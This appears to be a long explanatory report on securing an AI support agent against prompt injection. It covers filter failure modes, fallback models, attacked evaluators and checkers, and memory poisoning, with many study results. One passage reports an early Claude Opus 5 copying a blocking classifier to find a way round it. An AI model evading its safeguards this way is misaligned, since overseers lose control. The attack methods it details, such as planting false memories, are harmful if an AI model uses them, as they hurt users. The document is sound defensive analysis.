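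Filters also break down, time out and receive messages too long to process. A filter that "fails open" then lets the text through, so an attacker who can overload it can get past it. One that "fails closed" blocks the text, so a fault at the filter company stops the shop's support. The developer can choose differently for different tools. While the filter is down, the assistant could keep drafting replies for staff to check but lose access to `issue_refund`.

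Outsiders can also exploit false alarms. They can disrupt the shop without hijacking the assistant by sending text that merely looks like an attack. If `read_email` returns the latest 20 messages as one result and the filter blocks the whole result when any part looks suspicious, one message would hide 19 customers' emails. A comment posted under a descaling guide could make the guide unreadable to every agent that uses the same filter. An attacker could also hide a real attack among 300 suspicious messages sent in one morning, when the employee who reviews them normally checks two a day. Screening each message separately, holding suspicious ones for review and limiting alarms from any one sender would reduce the harm. A more sensitive filter would make such disruption easier.

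False alarms can force a developer to loosen a filter even without an attacker. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives, while continuing to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Those safeguards look for dangerous requests rather than injections, but both kinds of filter involve the same choice of threshold. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin against attempts to bypass its cybersecurity safeguards while it worked on the false positives.

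An agent may try to get round a filter that blocks its work. During internal use of an early version of Claude Opus 5, a classifier wrongly blocked a code change. The model ran its own copy of the classifier, worked out which part of the input had triggered the block and looked for a way around it. Anthropic found attempts to circumvent classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. No outsider was involved in this case, but a filter that an agent can copy and experiment on gives little protection if someone later hijacks the agent.

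### The fallback path

Blocking a request annoys users, so some systems hand it to an older model instead, as Anthropic does with some requests to Claude Fable 5.1. The older model is less capable of helping with dangerous work, which can reduce the risk of misuse, but it may also be easier to hijack.

In Anthropic's September browser tests without safeguards against injection, attacks succeeded far more often when the session had fallen back from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8. Of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1, 29 succeeded. The session had fallen back in 11 per cent of attempts, and these accounted for 20 of the 29 successes. The success rate was roughly 17 per cent after a fallback and about 0.9 per cent otherwise. Fable 5's one failure in auto mode also came after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

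The comparison isn't controlled. The sessions that triggered a classifier may have involved more vulnerable tasks, and attacks developed against Opus 4.7 may work well against its immediate successor. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, the fallback did no measurable harm. But the first version of Shade produced the same pattern in coding as in the browser. Its attacks succeeded in 9.77 per cent of the requests that fell back and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic says it is working to improve how its classifiers interact.

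A developer who tests only the main model would miss this weakness. In principle, an outsider could also trigger the fallback on purpose by including material the classifier flags, and the older model would then read the rest of the message.

### Misplaced confidence

After a filter has stopped every known attack, a developer may feel safe giving the assistant a more dangerous tool or no longer checking refunds. But a perfect score may be due more to a weak attacker than to a good defence. Gray Swan's original attacker had a 0 per cent success rate against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking in the graphical interface, even without safeguards. Because that test no longer distinguished between models, Anthropic commissioned the stronger attacker, which succeeded in 78.6 per cent of scenarios.

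VentureBeat overlooked this change when it compared the 78.6 per cent with a score of 0 per cent in coding. It described the two as the same attack in different settings and concluded that the narrow, constrained setting was the strongest. The coding score was above zero against the later Opus 4.8. Another VentureBeat article reported that Shade had a 7.03 per cent success rate in coding against that model, or 2.09 per cent with safeguards. *The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which Anthropic cites, found that adaptive attackers can defeat many published filters.

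Headlines can also credit the model with a whole system's result. The Decoder wrote in July that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection, based on the zero breaches in 129 environments. Opus 5 achieved that result with auto mode, inside Anthropic's own software. When the model ran without safeguards, testers breached 11 of the same environments. The shop's developer, who calls a model from a short loop, can't assume that auto mode comes with it.

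### The case for a filter

Filters are still worth using. In the July browser tests, auto mode reduced the number of environments testers could breach on Opus 4.8 from 81 to 1, without removing any of the agent's tools. A developer can also update a filter in response to a new attack much faster than a model maker can train a new model. Most hostile emails a small shop receives will probably be copies sent to thousands of addresses, which filters are well suited to catching.

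A filter can also make a determined attacker easier to notice. At its success rates on Opus 5, the stronger Shade would need an average of 1.1 attempts per success with the probes off and 5.5 with them on, if attempts were independent. The extra failures give the shop a chance to see several alarms from one sender and block the address. This works only if somebody looks at the alarms, which is realistic at two or three a day.

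The filter works best when the tools are already restricted. If the shop has a daily limit on automatic refunds, the filter makes losses less frequent, and the limit caps them on days when the filter fails. The developer should set that limit assuming the filter will catch nothing.

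## Evaluators and other components that check the agent's work

Developers also add components to improve the agent's results rather than to catch attacks, and these read the same outside material that an input filter reads. For example, the shop refunds kettles that arrive cracked, so customers now attach photographs. Some part of the program has to process the photograph before the assistant can tell whether a refund is due.

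### Three ways to improve results

A captioner is a model that turns an image into text. The program gives it the customer's photograph, and it returns something like "a white kettle with a crack below the spout". The program then adds this caption to the context along with the email.

An evaluator judges an attempt after the agent finishes it. It receives the task and a record of the agent's actions, and decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal. If it rejects the attempt, it writes advice, and the agent tries again with that advice in its context. Researchers call this design Reflexion:

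```
attempt = run_agent(task, advice = none)
verdict = evaluate(task, attempt)
if verdict is "reject":
    attempt = run_agent(task, advice = verdict.advice)
return attempt
```

A value function works before the agent acts. In a simple form of tree search, the agent suggests several next steps, such as drafting an apology, proposing a refund or asking for a clearer photograph. The value function scores each one, and the program runs the step that the search ranks best.

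An evaluator that reads finished attempts can't reverse a refund, so the shop would have to limit the assistant to proposing refunds until the evaluator accepts them. The evaluator's advice also gives attackers a new route to the agent. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that malicious feedback can steer an agent towards harmful goals, and they consider the integrity of the feedback's source paramount.

### The agent as a graph

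Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, measured how much such components help or hurt. Their Agent Robustness Evaluation framework represents the agent as a graph. The nodes are the environment, the components and a finish point, and an edge runs from each node to any node that takes its output as input. In the shop, one edge would run from the customer's photograph to the captioner, and another from the captioner to the policy model, which chooses the actions.

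Each edge *e* has a weight λ(*e*) for the adversarial influence of what passes along it. Let *c* be one such output, for example a caption. AdvIn(*c*) is the highest attack success rate that *c* could cause, whatever components come next, if the attacker reaches nothing further downstream. The weight is the average over the outputs that occur once the attacker has acted upstream:

λ(*e*) = E[AdvIn(*c*)]

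In the experiments, AdvIn(*c*) is 1 if a policy model that followed caption *c* perfectly would carry out the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 80 per cent of captions tell the policy model to pursue the attacker's goal, and the model obeys half of those captions. The edge into the policy model has weight 0.8, and the edge out of it has weight 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The incoming weight doesn't depend on how many hostile captions this model obeys, because a different model in the same place might obey them all. If the developer replaces the policy model, they need to remeasure only the outgoing edge.

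An edge that carries nothing in a run counts as 0 for that run. If the evaluator accepts 40 per cent of first attempts, a second attempt happens in only 60 per cent of runs, so the edges into it can have a weight of at most 0.6.

A component makes the agent more robust when the edge leaving it has a lower weight than the edge entering it, as with the policy model in the example. A new component that receives only trusted input may block hostile outputs from the others. One that receives input the attacker controls also adds an edge of weight 1 to the graph. Manadhata and Wing's sums include a new component, but only the edge weights can show whether it blocks an attack or passes it on, and only for attacks someone has tried.

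### Two hundred hostile listings

Wu and colleagues tested web agents on imitation classified-ad, shopping and forum sites. They wrote 200 adversarial tasks, each pairing an ordinary user request with an attacker's goal and a script that checked whether the agent had achieved that goal. Some goals were to make the agent believe something false about an item, such as its colour or price. Others were to make it take an action, such as adding a product to the basket or leaving a comment.

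The attacker was an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, and could change only their own listing. Depending on the test, they could add one piece of text or make an almost invisible change to one image that filled less than 5 per cent of the page the agent saw. The researchers chose tasks that an agent could complete when not under attack. They started each run on the page with the attacker's material, so the results don't account for the chance that an agent would never open that page.

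With GPT-4o as the policy model, planted text succeeded in 40 per cent of tasks. For altered images, the result depended on the captioner:

| How the agent handled images | Captions carrying the attacker's message | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate captioner with public weights | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o wrote its own captions | 38% | 19% |
| No captions | – | 10% |

An attacker who can download the captioner can tailor an image to it, and the captioner then passes the attacker's message to the policy model as ordinary text. GPT-4o ignored about two thirds of those messages, but the attack still succeeded three times as often as without captions. The last two rows use images tailored to other models, so a stronger attack might narrow the gap.

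### When the attacker reaches the checker

Wu and colleagues tested the evaluator and the value function on the agent with the public captioner, whose baseline was 31 per cent. They gave each component either a clean caption or one from the attacked captioner. The evaluator allowed one retry, and the tree search chose among three candidate actions at each step. The changes in brackets are relative to the baseline and are calculated from the absolute rates, because the paper's summaries give slightly different percentages.

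| What the attacker reached | With an evaluator | With a value function |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model only | 25% (−19%) | 26% (−16%) |
| Policy model and checker | 36% (+16%) | 38% (+23%) |
| Checker only | 8% | 8% |

A checker helped until the attacker could reach its inputs, after which it appeared to hurt. In the last row, the policy model read only clean captions, but the attack still worked through the checker alone, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 8 per cent of tasks.

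The edge weights help explain how an evaluator can make matters worse. It prevents some hijacks by rejecting the attempts, but its retries create others:

| Per 100 tasks | Hijacked first attempts | Evaluator rejects | Second attempts add | Final hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker reaches policy model only | 31 | 13 | 7 | 25 |
| Attacker reaches both | 31 | 10 | 15 | 36 |
| Attacker reaches evaluator only | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

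The attacked evaluator accepted slightly more hijacked attempts, but most of the damage came from second attempts, after it had rejected some good work and written advice that favoured the attacker. If the evaluator had been able to stop the agent but not request a retry, the final figure would have been 21 instead of 36. The user would have received nothing in the rejected cases, but the evaluator would still have reduced the number of hijacks.

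Tree search has a similar weakness. To compare actions, it has to evaluate some that the policy model would be unlikely to choose. If one of those actions helps the attacker, a manipulated value function can give it the highest score.

Some of these differences are small. If each rate covers all 200 tasks, the attacked evaluator added ten hijacks to the baseline's 62, and the attacked value function added 14. If the runs were independent, chance would produce gaps that large more than one time in four for the evaluator and about one time in seven for the value function. The difference between a clean checker and an attacked one is better established, since chance would produce it only about one time in 60 for the evaluator and one time in 100 for the value function. All the configurations faced the same tasks, which probably makes the comparisons somewhat more reliable than these odds suggest.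 There is fairly good evidence that it matters whether an attacker can reach the checker, but weaker evidence that an attacked checker is worse than none.

### Defences that were themselves within reach

Wu and colleagues also tested defences for the agent that used the public captioner. Marking the outside data and telling the model to trust images over conflicting text didn't lower the 31 per cent rate. Neither did telling it to stop as soon as it noticed a conflict. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text beforehand lowered the rate to 27.5 per cent.

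A consistency check did much better. The program gave GPT-4o each image separately, asked for a new caption and replaced the old text if the two disagreed. This cut the captioner attack's success rate to nearly zero but required many extra model calls, because 70 per cent of the pages had more than ten images.

The check also reads the attacker's image. Wu and colleagues had already found that altered images could corrupt 38 per cent of GPT-4o's captions, so they could reuse that edge weight without another experiment. This puts an upper limit of 38 per cent on the success rate of an attacker who targets the check. The measured rate for the agent that relied on GPT-4o's captions was 19 per cent. Even so, the near-zero result applied only to an attacker who kept targeting the old captioner.

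### Evidence from newer models

These experiments used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models resist planted text much better. A checker may therefore offer less benefit relative to its risk, because it can prevent few hijacks if the policy model rarely makes a hijacked attempt. The checker's advice could still do harm if the policy model is more likely to follow it than text on a web page.

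Close replications are scarce. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes adversarial testing of verification and enforcement systems as "systematically absent from the literature". *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with and without a reflection step, using four recent models and the same attacks and tools. But each model had only 30 runs per design, so a five-point difference like the one Wu and colleagues found would be one or two runs.

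In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) tested several kinds of agent against an attacker who could write directly into the agent's plan. Agents that reflected or searched among alternatives were hijacked somewhat more often than agents that worked step by step, but the margins of error overlapped. Instructions planted in tool results, which are the shop's main concern, rarely worked. Wang also found that agent frameworks commonly let the program record a safety warning from the reflection step and carry on. Making the warning stop the run greatly reduced successful attacks, even though the check itself was not improved.

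Other work confirms that judges can be misled through what they read. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the agents' written reasoning in 800 records of web tasks, leaving their actions and the pages unchanged. This raised leading judges' rate of wrong approvals by up to 90 per cent. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that imperceptible changes to pictures could inflate judges' scores for image quality and safety. Neither experiment measured whether an agent was worse off with such a judge than without one.

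There is also evidence that not every exposed checker is a liability. *ActGuard* (2026) presents a verifier that examines planted text before the agent acts. When the attacks included an instruction aimed at the verifier, security did not systematically worsen with any of three verifier models. The paper attributes this to presenting the suspicious text to the verifier as labelled evidence, separate from its own criteria. However, only labels within the model's input separate the two, so an attacker who refined the instruction over many attempts might do better.

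Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested a verifier for customer-service agents that reads the entire conversation, including everything the customer writes. Before the agent changes a booking, for example, the verifier checks the action against company policy and either allows it or explains what is missing. The researchers ran 50 airline tasks four times each and counted the tasks that the agent completed correctly every time:

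| Agent's model | Without the verifier | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% |

With the verifier, all three agents refused all 24 requests that broke the airline's policy, in every trial. Three adversarial probes did not make the verifier's refusals less accurate. These results suggest that an attacker with access to a checker's input can cause harm but won't always succeed.

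Hiding the conversation from the verifier would have removed the customer's influence, but it made the verifier block legitimate requests. Kang and colleagues tested this in a simpler version that had the policy but no checklist. In 104 trials where the agent should have made a change, the verifier allowed none of the changes, because it couldn't check whether the customer had agreed to them.

### Choosing what a checker reads

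Companies have handled this trade-off differently. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a checker in Google's browser called the User Alignment Critic. The critic receives the user's goal and metadata about the proposed action, but no unfiltered web content. It can veto an action and send feedback to the planning model, which may return control to the user after repeated failures. A web page can't write to the critic directly, so the design follows the rule that Wu and colleagues' data support.

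According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode also restricts its action classifier's input to the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program removes tool results, to keep planted text out, and the agent's own explanations, which could otherwise persuade the classifier to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when the user's messages were also removed, but it then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

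The restricted classifier still missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. It also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Because of the restriction, if the agent names an order that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the number in a record or invented it. An attacker can still try to hijack the main agent and have it propose an action that looks harmless, although a filter on tool results makes that harder.

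OpenAI gives its checker more to read. *Running Codex safely* describes a separate reviewer that uses the planned action and recent context to decide whether to allow actions that would go beyond the coding agent's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer denied 99.3 per cent of synthetic prompt-injection cases involving running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading data, and 90.3 per cent of cases in which the agent was overeager. However, human and automated attackers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The two companies used different tests, so their figures don't show which design is safer.

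All three checkers can send an agent back to try again. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex completed its work by a safer route after more than half of denials, so the feedback is useful. But retrying also gives a hijacked agent another attempt, much as it did with the evaluator. Auto mode therefore stops and asks the user after three denials in a row or 20 in total, and Codex also stops after repeated denials.

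The shop could apply the same choices to refunds:

| What the refund checker reads | How a customer could influence it | What it can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request and proposed refund | Through the details the agent puts in the proposal | Whether the refund matches the request |
| The above and the agent's explanation | Also by misleading the agent into writing a false justification | Whether the agent's stated reason fits the policy |
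| The above and the customer's email and photograph | Directly | Whether the customer's evidence supports a refund |

A checker can't confirm the crack without seeing the customer's photograph, so it can't be isolated from the customer's material. The shop could use two checkers, one for the order and amount, which sees none of that material, and one for the photograph. If each could only block the refund and neither could write advice, a doctored photograph might get past the second checker but couldn't change the first one's decision.

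## Persistent memory and instructions that outlast a session

The shop's assistant starts every session knowing nothing of the last one. If an employee mentioned on Monday that the wholesaler had run out of K2 seals, someone has to mention it again on Tuesday. The developer therefore adds persistent memory, which is text that the agent stores in one session and can read in later ones. The loop gains a line at each end, and the model gains a tool, `save_note`, that it can call in between:

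```
notes = load_notes(user_message)
context = developer_instructions + tool_descriptions
          + notes + user_message
run the loop as before; the model may call save_note
save_summary(context)
```

An attacker had to succeed against the earlier versions before the employee closed the window. With memory, an attacker can spread an attack over time (Microsoft, 2026). Planting false facts or instructions in the memory store is called memory poisoning.

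In Manadhata and Wing's terms, the store is another persistent data item, and the three new functions are new methods. If each of these has a damage potential of 1 and an effort of 1, the invented score for methods rises from 14.75 to 17.75, and the one for data rises from 1.5 to 2.5. Neither score accounts for how long a hostile item stays in the system.

### Forms of memory

Agents keep several kinds of memory, and outsiders can get text into each of them by a different route.

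| Form | What causes a write | Whose text can end up in it | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved fact | The model calls a tool such as `save_note` | The employee's, or that of anyone the model has read | At the start of a session, or when a search finds it |
| Automatic summary | The program reaches the end of a session | That of anyone in the context | At the start of a session, or when a search finds it |
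| Past case | The program stores a finished task, in some systems only if the user was satisfied | That of whoever requested the task or wrote material for it | When a new request resembles the old one |
| Instruction file | A person edits it, or an agent with access to files does | That of anyone who can change the file | At the start of every session |
| Compaction summary | The context is nearly full, so the program replaces it with a summary | That of anyone in the context | At every later call in the session, and in later sessions if the program saves it |

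*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) classifies memory writes by what triggers them and what determines their content. When the model obeys a direct request to remember something, the request determines both. Many agents also have a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful, so an outsider can get a false claim stored by making it look useful, without asking the agent to save it. Compaction, which summarizes a long conversation to free up context, can store information without the model deciding to save any particular item. An outsider can trigger it sooner by sending a long message.

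Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, or "skill". Dash and colleagues consider a skill a more serious target than a stored fact because the agent carries out its steps in later tasks. HERMES, an agent system from Nous Research, also revises its skills as it uses them. It treats any step that ran without an error as validated, so a step planted by an attacker can become more firmly established with every use.

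Dash and colleagues compared HERMES with OpenClaw on a benchmark of 3,240 attacks, running both on GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES saves more freely than OpenClaw and copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent searches it. HERMES stored the planted item in 66.67 per cent of cases and OpenClaw in 34.25 per cent. Once stored, the item influenced a follow-up session 64.70 per cent of the time in HERMES and 17.40 per cent in OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results suggests that about 43 per cent of attacks on HERMES and 5 per cent on OpenClaw were both stored and influenced a later session. In many of these tests the hostile material arrived as a labelled block of text rather than through a tool, so the gap between the two agents is more informative than either figure alone.

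### One note through four stages

*MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, follows a planted item through four stages: writing to memory, storage, recall, and the resulting action. In the shop, these stages might go as follows.

A stranger emails the shop's support address about bulk orders and mentions in passing that the shop's bookkeeper receives a copy of every refund confirmation. The address given for the bookkeeper is the stranger's own. When an employee asks the assistant to summarize the morning's messages, it writes a good summary but also saves the remark about the bookkeeper to its memory as a fact about how the shop works.

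*Storage.* The note sits among forty others about suppliers, opening hours and leaking kettles. Nothing else happens, and the employee deletes the email.

Three weeks later, a different employee asks the assistant to confirm the refund on order 4417. `load_notes` searches for notes about refunds, and the results include the stranger's.

*Action.* The assistant sends the confirmation to the customer and a copy to the "bookkeeper", so the stranger learns the customer's name, address and order. No hostile email enters the context that day, and the employee's request is innocent.

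The input filter could have blocked the email three weeks earlier, but the email contained no obvious command. A checker that compares the proposed message with the employee's request could still detect the extra recipient. But if the checker also reads the assistant's notes, it will find a note that appears to justify including that recipient.

An attack can fail at any stage, and a single success rate doesn't show where. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) tracked planted text through five memory systems. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked through 93 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with a new session for each task. The hostile text appeared once, in a tool result during the first session, and could reach later sessions only through memory. The table gives the results for text that an automated attacker had refined in practice runs. The last column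 gives the overall rate for unrefined text.

| Memory system | Stored | Recalled in later tasks | Acted on when recalled | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, unrefined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.85% | 93.37% | 47.13% | 44.01% | 21.02% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.61% | 30.41% | 9.31% | 7.76% |
| Letta | 95.70% | 72.21% | 64.06% | 46.26% | 15.30% |
| Mem0 | 77.42% | 71.65% | 29.33% | 21.02% | 7.90% |
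| Memora | 98.92% | 92.81% | 32.07% | 29.76% | 20.38% |

Graphiti stored the hostile text every time, so a developer who tested only storage would have ranked it the least safe, yet it had the fewest affected tasks. Its search returns short facts about how things are related, and these often leave out the planted text.

### Why deleting the email is not enough

While the stranger's email was in the context, the program had a record that `read_email` had returned it. But when the model calls `save_note`, the program receives a sentence written by the assistant and stores it as the assistant's own. A summary makes the origin even harder to trace, because it rewords the stranger's claim and mixes it with information from the employee and the manual. Dash and colleagues write that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from.

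Recall then puts the sentence in a more trusted place than it came from. In HERMES, it enters the system prompt beside the developer's instructions, so a stranger's remark becomes a standing instruction that nobody at the shop approved.

Memory also produces copies of hostile content. After the assistant sends a confirmation to the false bookkeeper, the summary of that session may record this, and the store then holds both the rule and a record of the assistant following it. Yang and colleagues left recalled notes out of the material that each session wrote back, but copies still appeared in all five systems because the agent's own actions and answers repeated the content. With the refined attack, 63 per cent of the A-MEM sessions that recalled hostile material recalled at least one copy, as did 37 per cent of those in Graphiti. Deleting only the original note would then have left the copies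 in place.

A thorough clean-up therefore has to find every note derived from the email, and if nothing records where each note came from, somebody has to read the notes and guess. The shop could restore a backup of the memory from before the email arrived, but it would lose every useful note written since. It also has to discover the problem first. Microsoft notes that investigation is harder when the effects appear outside the context that caused them. An employee who spots the odd recipient in April has little reason to suspect a March message about bulk orders.

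### How much access an attacker needs

Early research often assumed that the attacker could edit the memory directly. In the shop, that would require the owner's login or a break-in at the company that hosts the store. Such an attacker can skip the write stage and word the note however they like, but with that much access they may have easier ways to rob the shop.

Tests that start from a contaminated store are still useful, because they show what protection remains after the write has succeeded. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on a defence that a language model revises repeatedly after studying its failures. Attacks through contaminated memory succeeded 6.7 per cent of the time against this defence, and the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack rose from 56 to 86 per cent. A defence can therefore stop many harmful actions after a bad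 note is in place, although this one had been revised using failures from the same benchmark.

An ordinary user of a shared agent needs much less access, and the author of a document needs less still.

### An ordinary user of a shared agent

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that a user could poison a shared memory just by asking questions. Their attack, MINJA, targets agents that store past cases and use the three to five most similar ones as examples when answering a new question. The attacker's questions lead the agent to produce faulty reasoning, which the program stores as a case. When another user asks something similar, the agent imitates the faulty reasoning. In a medical setting, for example, a request for one patient's prescriptions would return another patient's.

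The researchers used GPT-4 or GPT-4o to run three agents, which handled health records, online shopping and general-knowledge questions. In most tests, they mixed 15 attack queries with 50 ordinary ones, then asked 30 new questions about the attacker's target. On average, 98.2 per cent of attack queries produced a malicious record, and 76.8 per cent of the later questions got the answer the attacker wanted. The rate for later questions ranged from 57.0 per cent on one set of hospital records to 98.9 per cent for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. Performance on other questions fell by less than 2 per cent except in the general-knowledge test, where it fell by 10 points, so users would have seen few signs of a problem.

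The conditions favoured the attacker. Nearly a quarter of the queries were hostile, the memory started empty or with four records, and none of the ordinary queries concerned the attacker's target. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on a health-records agent under conditions less favourable to the attacker. They used one pair of patients, one question and 50 variants of the attack. In some runs the memory began with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient.

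| Agent's model | Empty memory, 3 records retrieved | Six records in memory, 3 retrieved | 5 retrieved | 10 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% | 20% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.94% | 0% | 13.33% | 27.27% |

When the agent retrieved only three records, the correct ones about the patient could leave no room for the false ones, but when it retrieved more, the false records came back too. Sunil and colleagues conclude that attacking a real hospital system with millions of records would be very hard.

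That goes further than one question about one patient can support, and Dong and colleagues' data support a narrower conclusion. When they raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent on one set of hospital records, where questions about different patients look much alike. For the shopping agent, it fell only from 98.9 to 97.8 per cent. A large memory seems to protect the agent only if it holds correct records that resemble the question the attacker is waiting for. The shop could therefore store a correct note about refund confirmations before any stranger supplies a false one.

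### The author of a document

The attacker who wrote to the shop about bulk orders never used the assistant. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, studied this kind of attacker with Claude Code and OpenClaw. Their attacker publishes a document but can't query the agent, see its output or access the user's computer. A user asks the agent a harmless question about the document. In a later session, the user asks for an ordinary office task, such as creating a calendar event, and the researchers check whether the agent also sends private information to the attacker.

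The study ran 360 such documents, as plain text, PDFs and images, through each agent with three models. Claude Code stored the hostile rule in 66.9 per cent of cases and acted on it in 81.7 per cent of later-session trials. For OpenClaw, the figures were 73.7 and 55.5 per cent. The later-session rates appear to cover only cases where the rule was already in memory, since Claude Code's is higher than its storage rate. If so, the whole attack worked about 55 per cent of the time on Claude Code and 41 per cent on OpenClaw.

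The tests used two versions of DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3-Max, not Anthropic's models, so the results for Claude Code describe the surrounding software paired with other companies' models. The results also vary a lot by model. With Qwen3-Max, Claude Code leaked information during the first session in only 6.4 per cent of cases but in 70.0 per cent of later-session trials, so a developer who tested that combination one session at a time would have thought it fairly safe.

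Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested more of the leading models of spring 2026, with 700 pairs of documents and attacker's goals. When the model controlled its own memory tool, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5 per cent of the false memories meant to change an agent's actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5 per cent of these, but it stored 64.2 per cent of the false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs. Sonnet's main advantage was in refusing to save false memories. The gap was smaller when a planted memory was already in context and the model had a related task to do. Sonnet then acted on the memory 60 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for GPT-5.5.

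The software around the model also mattered. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in a setup modelled on ChatGPT but less in setups modelled on Claude and Gemini, which present documents and memory tools differently. A separate program that monitors the conversation and selects what to save usually stored fewer false memories than the model's own tool. The topic of the later request mattered most. A language model that selected which memories to load picked the planted one for 90 to 98 per cent of related requests and 3 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones. The stranger's note would therefore rarely be loaded while the assistant answered questions about descaling, and staff could use the assistant for weeks without seeing anything wrong.

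### How long a planted note lasts

Huang and colleagues also gave the agents harmless question-answering tasks between the write and the request that should trigger the rule. They used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and four kinds of office work. They saw no consistent decline, and individual results do go up and down. The averages over the four kinds of work, however, fall at every step:

| Harmless tasks in between | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
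|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 90.0% | 82.5% | 79.2% | 76.7% |
| OpenClaw | 70.8% | 64.2% | 61.7% | 56.7% |

Much of the drop comes from a few settings. When Claude Code filled in forms, success fell from 86.7 to 50.0 per cent, but for calendar events it fell only from 96.7 to 93.3 per cent. The rule weakens slowly, and a support assistant would finish five tasks in less than a morning.

Yang and colleagues tested a much fuller memory, loaded with about 48 ordinary conversations before the attack. They then ran 31 sequences of mixed tasks, once for each of four attacker goals. The refined attack affected between 0 and 5.32 per cent of later tasks, depending on the memory system. In Memora, which had the highest rate, the attack still worked at least once in 45.16 per cent of runs. If an assistant keeps the note for a year, even a low rate per task gives the attack many chances to work.

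Letta was the most affected system when its memory started empty, but none of its tasks were affected when its memory started full. It permanently keeps a small core of memories in the context, and Yang and colleagues suggest that existing notes may influence which new ones get in. Poisoning also made three of the systems, A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, worse at answering questions about the harmless conversations, so the shop can lose useful memories in an attack even if the planted instruction never takes effect.

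### Attempts on commercial products

Companies have already tried this on the public, for advertising. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that businesses were putting hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opened the visitor's own AI assistant with instructions to remember the company as a trusted source, or one to recommend first. *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Microsoft's count of more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Microsoft counted attempts, so the figure doesn't show how many assistants stored the recommendation or changed their advice because of it.

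The buttons put the company's text into the box where the user normally types, so an assistant that trusted user input but not web pages would have treated the text as the user's own.

To check whether their attacks also worked on live products, Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 on each of three public web interfaces, choosing only attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did in 22. Because of this selection, the figures confirm that the products were vulnerable but don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

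### Limiting who can write and whose notes come back

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to follow instructions in a document or email to save something. Huang and colleagues placed such a reminder before and after the user's request and tested it on the calendar task. On Claude Code, the storage rate fell from 83.3 to 6.7 per cent for PDFs but only from 96.7 to 84.4 per cent for plain text. The agents opened PDFs with a tool, whereas the plain text went straight into the task, so the model may have been less able to distinguish it from the user's own words. Employees who paste emails into the chat window could face the same problem. The reminder also told the agent to ask before acting on a stored rule that might disclose information, but this made almost no difference once the rule was in memory. The attack's success rate stayed at 96.7 per cent on Claude Code and fell from 97.8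 to 96.7 per cent on OpenClaw.

A better-written instruction can do more, though not for every model. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to improve their instruction. With the improved version, the rate at which GPT-5.4 stored false preferences and beliefs fell from 99.4 per cent to zero, or to 2.6 per cent against an adaptive attacker. Kimi-K2.6's rate fell from 95.0 to 6.2 per cent, but was 64.6 per cent against the adaptive attacker. The models still saved memories when users directly asked them to.

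The program could enforce a stricter rule, without relying on the model, by disabling `save_note` and `save_summary` as soon as a session has read an email or a web page. Strangers' text could then not reach the memory through those tools, but a support assistant reads email in almost every session, so it would remember very little. The shop might prefer a button that lets employees write notes themselves. Employees would record less than an automatic summary does, and they could still copy a false claim from an email, but they would have read the claim before saving it.

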